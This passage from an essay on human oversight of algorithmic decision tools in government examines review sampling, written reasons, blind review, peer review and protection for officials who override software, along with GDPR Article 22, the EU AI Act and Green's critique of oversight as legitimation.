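The study is a better test of whether review corrects drafts than of whether judges work differently because they expect review. Reviewers selected drafts after the judges had written them, and they could select any judge's draft. If the prospect of review made judges more careful, it would have improved reviewed and unreviewed cases alike, so comparing the two groups would not show the effect.

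The Board still reviews randomly selected drafts. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony from Congress's audit office, Curda (2023) explains that reviewers look for errors the Board considers "undebatable". Most of the review attorneys and their chief must agree on an error before the judge gets a memo, and the judge can then leave the draft unchanged. Over three years, the court sent back about 80 percent of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained its findings adequately. Reviewers who look only for undebatable errors could easily miss an inadequate explanation.

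An agency that reviews a random sample of decisions also needs to check its reviewers. Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest comparing the reviewers' verdicts with an outside measure. If courts send back decisions that reviewers passed as often as decisions they never reviewed, the agency should reconsider its standard. Ho, Marcus and Ray also recommend telling officials promptly when a reviewer finds no error. An official who hears only about mistakes may come to see every review as a threat.

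### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

An agency can also make agreement as much work as disagreement. In the earlier threshold example, an extra cost of 4 for granting a visa against a red flag lowered the officer's threshold for refusal from 0.5 to 0.3. If she also has to explain refusals that match the flag, she refuses when

10p + 4 > 10(1 − p) + 4, which gives p > 0.5.

If an official must give reasons whether she agrees or disagrees with the software, the burden is the same either way. A later reviewer also has her reasons to examine in cases where everyone agreed.

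The drawback of written reasons is the time they take. If each takes three minutes to write, explaining 100 departures takes 5 hours a month, and explaining all 1,000 decisions takes 50 hours. Officers short of time may paste in a stock paragraph, as they did in Croydon.

The office could reduce the work by asking for reasons in a random tenth of all decisions, whether the officer agreed or disagreed with the system. It would again collect about 100 reasons, and the officer's threshold would stay at 0.5 because agreeing and disagreeing would carry the same expected burden. But the office would have to stop demanding reasons for every departure. If it kept that rule and added reasons for one agreement in nine, agreeing would carry an average burden of only 0.44, and her threshold would rise only from 0.30 to 0.32.

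This version has drawbacks too. Designers would lose most of the explanations that could show them where the software goes wrong. An officer who has to give reasons only after deciding may also simply defend her choice, as Tetlock's experiments suggest.

Regulators give mixed advice on when officials should explain their decisions. The EDPS paper says operators might need to explain why they reject an output but doesn't suggest the same for accepting one, which would repeat the imbalance between the two. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection regulator, says training should enable staff to justify both. Neither document tests which approach works better.

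### A first judgment before the recommendation appears

People tend to hold on to the first information they see, even when it is a poor guide. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence how an official interprets everything they read afterwards. It suggests a technique known as cognitive forcing, in which staff make several decisions before the algorithm gives its answers, and the two sets are then compared.

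The EDPS paper describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. According to the paper, clinicians in some hospitals now give their own reading first.

Recording officials' first judgment also lets reviewers see how often officials change it to match the tool's recommendation. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases, but this agreement rate alone doesn't show how many decisions the tool changed.

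But the technique doesn't make it easier to disagree with the label. A visa officer who disagrees still has to fill in the same form and face the same manager. The first judgment also gives the manager something new to examine. If the manager can see each change of mind, an officer might stick to a poor first judgment to look confident, as some of Almog's freelancers seemed to do, or guess what the label will be and record that as her own judgment. She would have less reason to do either if first judgments went only to auditors, as totals for the whole office, and not to the manager who appraises her.

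The technique also takes time, because the officer has to reach a view from the papers alone. The EDPS paper suggests it for non-urgent tasks. An office whose targets allow six minutes per file would have to change those targets or use the technique on only a sample of files.

### Reviewers who don't see the rating

A manager who hasn't seen the software's label can't be misled by it directly, which keeps the two checks from failing together. The EDPS paper distinguishes two forms of the "four-eyes principle", under which two people check a decision. In the sequential form, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In the parallel form, each decides without knowing the other's answer.

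Hiding the label from the manager doesn't help if he can work it out. If the rule sends him only red-flagged files that an officer wants to approve, he knows that every approval he reviews was flagged. Blind review therefore works only if he also receives files for other reasons, preferably through random selection. Blind review also takes longer than an ordinary check, because he has to decide the case himself instead of reading the officer's reasons.

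The best evidence on independent second judgments comes from a randomized trial that Ho began in 2014 with the food safety inspectors of King County, which includes Seattle. Half of the staff, chosen at random, took part in peer review for 16 weeks. One day a week, each inspector worked with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading inspections, and each scored the violations separately. According to *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho's 2017 paper on the trial, the pairs then discussed where they differed. Managers used the results to plan training on the most confusing rules.

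Inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed nearly 60 percent of the time. Peer review raised the number of violations they detected by 17 to 19 percent. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so differences between inspectors narrowed. Staff had feared the reviews would cause tension, but many said they learned from them. One inspector with 18 years' experience routinely asked delis to take their meat slicers apart, and three colleagues said they had learned from working with him. The county kept peer review after the trial.

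More citations don't prove that the inspectors were more often right. Missing a violation in front of a colleague may be more embarrassing than citing a doubtful one, so some of the increase could have come from inspectors anticipating review. The trial also combined separate scoring, discussion and extra training, and no software recommended an outcome. The trial does show that colleagues can examine one another's work without the resentment that review from above often causes.

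In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to discuss sentences. Judge Theodore Levin of Detroit reported that the meetings affected about a third of sentencing decisions. A Chinese judge whose draft ruling sets off a warning also learns that others would decide differently, but the superiors who can affect her career learn this too.

Peer review also takes staff time. If a joint inspection takes as long as a solo one, two inspectors who spend one day in five inspecting together lose about a tenth of their usual output. Ho, Marcus and Ray note that colleagues may also settle on the same wrong reading of the rules and approve each other's mistakes.

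### Protecting officials who disagree in good faith

None of these arrangements will help much if officials expect punishment for disagreeing. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft cites a case from the Polish job centres in which a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it", and said they would have to explain themselves. This is more direct evidence of anticipated review than the low override rate, though it rests on one caseworker's memory of a pilot. The EDPS paper adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Officials in those offices could therefore have followed the tool because their managers were worried about being checked.

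The Dutch draft recommends that staff have the authority to overrule an algorithm without being punished for a mistake, and that training make this clear. It also says that staff may face consequences for wrong decisions and that the organisation should assess their work. These aims conflict unless the agency separates honest mistakes from carelessness. The agency could protect an officer who read the file and recorded a specific fact that contradicted the label, even if the applicant later overstayed. It would also have to question officers who followed a label against clear evidence, or following the label would remain the safer choice.

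A right to reply to reviewers can also protect officials' judgment. When the appeals body of the Social Security Administration sends a case back, the judge who decided it can object. If the appeals judge responds and they still disagree, a panel of two managers from each level considers the dispute. Successful objections count in the judge's favour in the agency's quality statistics. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that participants think the scheme has improved relations between the two levels. By contrast, the Jiangxi judges with a formal right to reply were reluctant to use it.

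Formal protection can't outweigh everything else an organisation rewards. The EDPS paper describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending saw recommendations from an AI system that either was or wasn't designed to reduce bias. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first, even when nobody had stated those interests. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, staff could override the automated notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

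Workload can have the same effect. The Dutch draft sets no minimum time per decision, because the time needed depends on the case, but it tells organisations to ask how long staff take and whether they have daily quotas. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (July 2025), which announced the final guidance, also warns about time pressure.

An agency can test whether staff feel free to disagree with the software by planting wrong recommendations in test cases, which the Dutch draft calls mystery shopping. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into luggage scans and tell screeners immediately whether they missed them. If officers follow 20 of 50 planted errors, the agency has measured their deference without relying on what anyone says about their motives. Officers who know about the tests also have a reason to question the software, because they could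 be caught agreeing with an error. But the draft warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to challenge an algorithm openly, so an agency that wants honest answers should probably keep individual results out of appraisals.

### What the law requires of the person who decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them in some circumstances, such as when a law authorises them. The restriction doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved, so agencies have a strong incentive to show that an official took part. Under European guidelines, an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct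 staff not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice widened the article's scope in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders, who then decided whether to grant loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a risk label in a public office could count as a decision if officials nearly always follow it. Because this test concerns the label's influence, it may not matter whether an official follows the label because she trusts it or because she fears her manager. The argument would apply more strongly to the Polish profiles, which caseworkers rarely changed, than to Croydon's red rating, which officers often overruled.

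The Dutch finance ministry asked the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to software that selects tax returns and benefit claims for checking. The regulator's *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) concluded that, under certain conditions, such selection needs no specific law if a person then meaningfully assesses the case. Whether the selection is legal therefore depends partly on what officials do afterwards.

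Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in benefits, migration and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias. The article has no comparable provision for officials who recognise a mistake but are afraid to say so, although another part of the Act requires organisations to give overseers training, authority and support. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

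Britain has taken a more permissive approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law and defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Organisations may make significant decisions automatically if they inform the people affected and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A British agency therefore has less reason to pretend that an official made the decision, but more of the protection depends on applicants asking for a review, which many never do.

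### Does human oversight legitimise flawed tools?

Green doubts that frontline staff can reliably oversee algorithms. He also argues that policies like these make flawed or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, and give governments a false sense of security. Instead of defending a dubious risk score, an agency can say that an official makes the final decision.

He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Before introducing labels, a visa office would have to show that its officers could detect wrong ones, rather than point to a manager's signature afterwards.

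Some evidence from child protection suggests that human oversight can work under the right conditions. Screeners in Allegheny often departed from scores that were wrong, and children in the Colorado trial seemed to do better when teams could see a score and were free to ignore it. These results are consistent with Green's argument, which is that oversight is unreliable, not that it always fails. An agency could use a similar trial to provide the evidence he asks for.

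The EDPS paper accepts much of Green's diagnosis but keeps the human overseer as one safeguard among several. It warns agencies not to use people to make up for a defective system. It also presents the researcher Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into institutions, which assumes that overseers will sometimes be wrong or self-interested. Overseers would rotate and decide in groups, people could challenge the results in court, and agencies would publish tests of how well the oversight works. Much of this is compatible with Green's plan.

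A harder problem for Green is that agencies would write their own justifications. The Board of Veterans' Appeals also measured its own quality, and it published a figure that was misleading for years. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used its review programme to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Green makes a similar point about human oversight, although the Board's programme involved no algorithm. Ames and colleagues argue that accurate decisions require outside pressure as well as better management within the agency.

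Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend that agencies publish anonymised data on individual cases, including which ones reviewers selected and what they found. Outside researchers could then repeat the comparison that exposed the Board's programme without relying on the agency's own accuracy rate.
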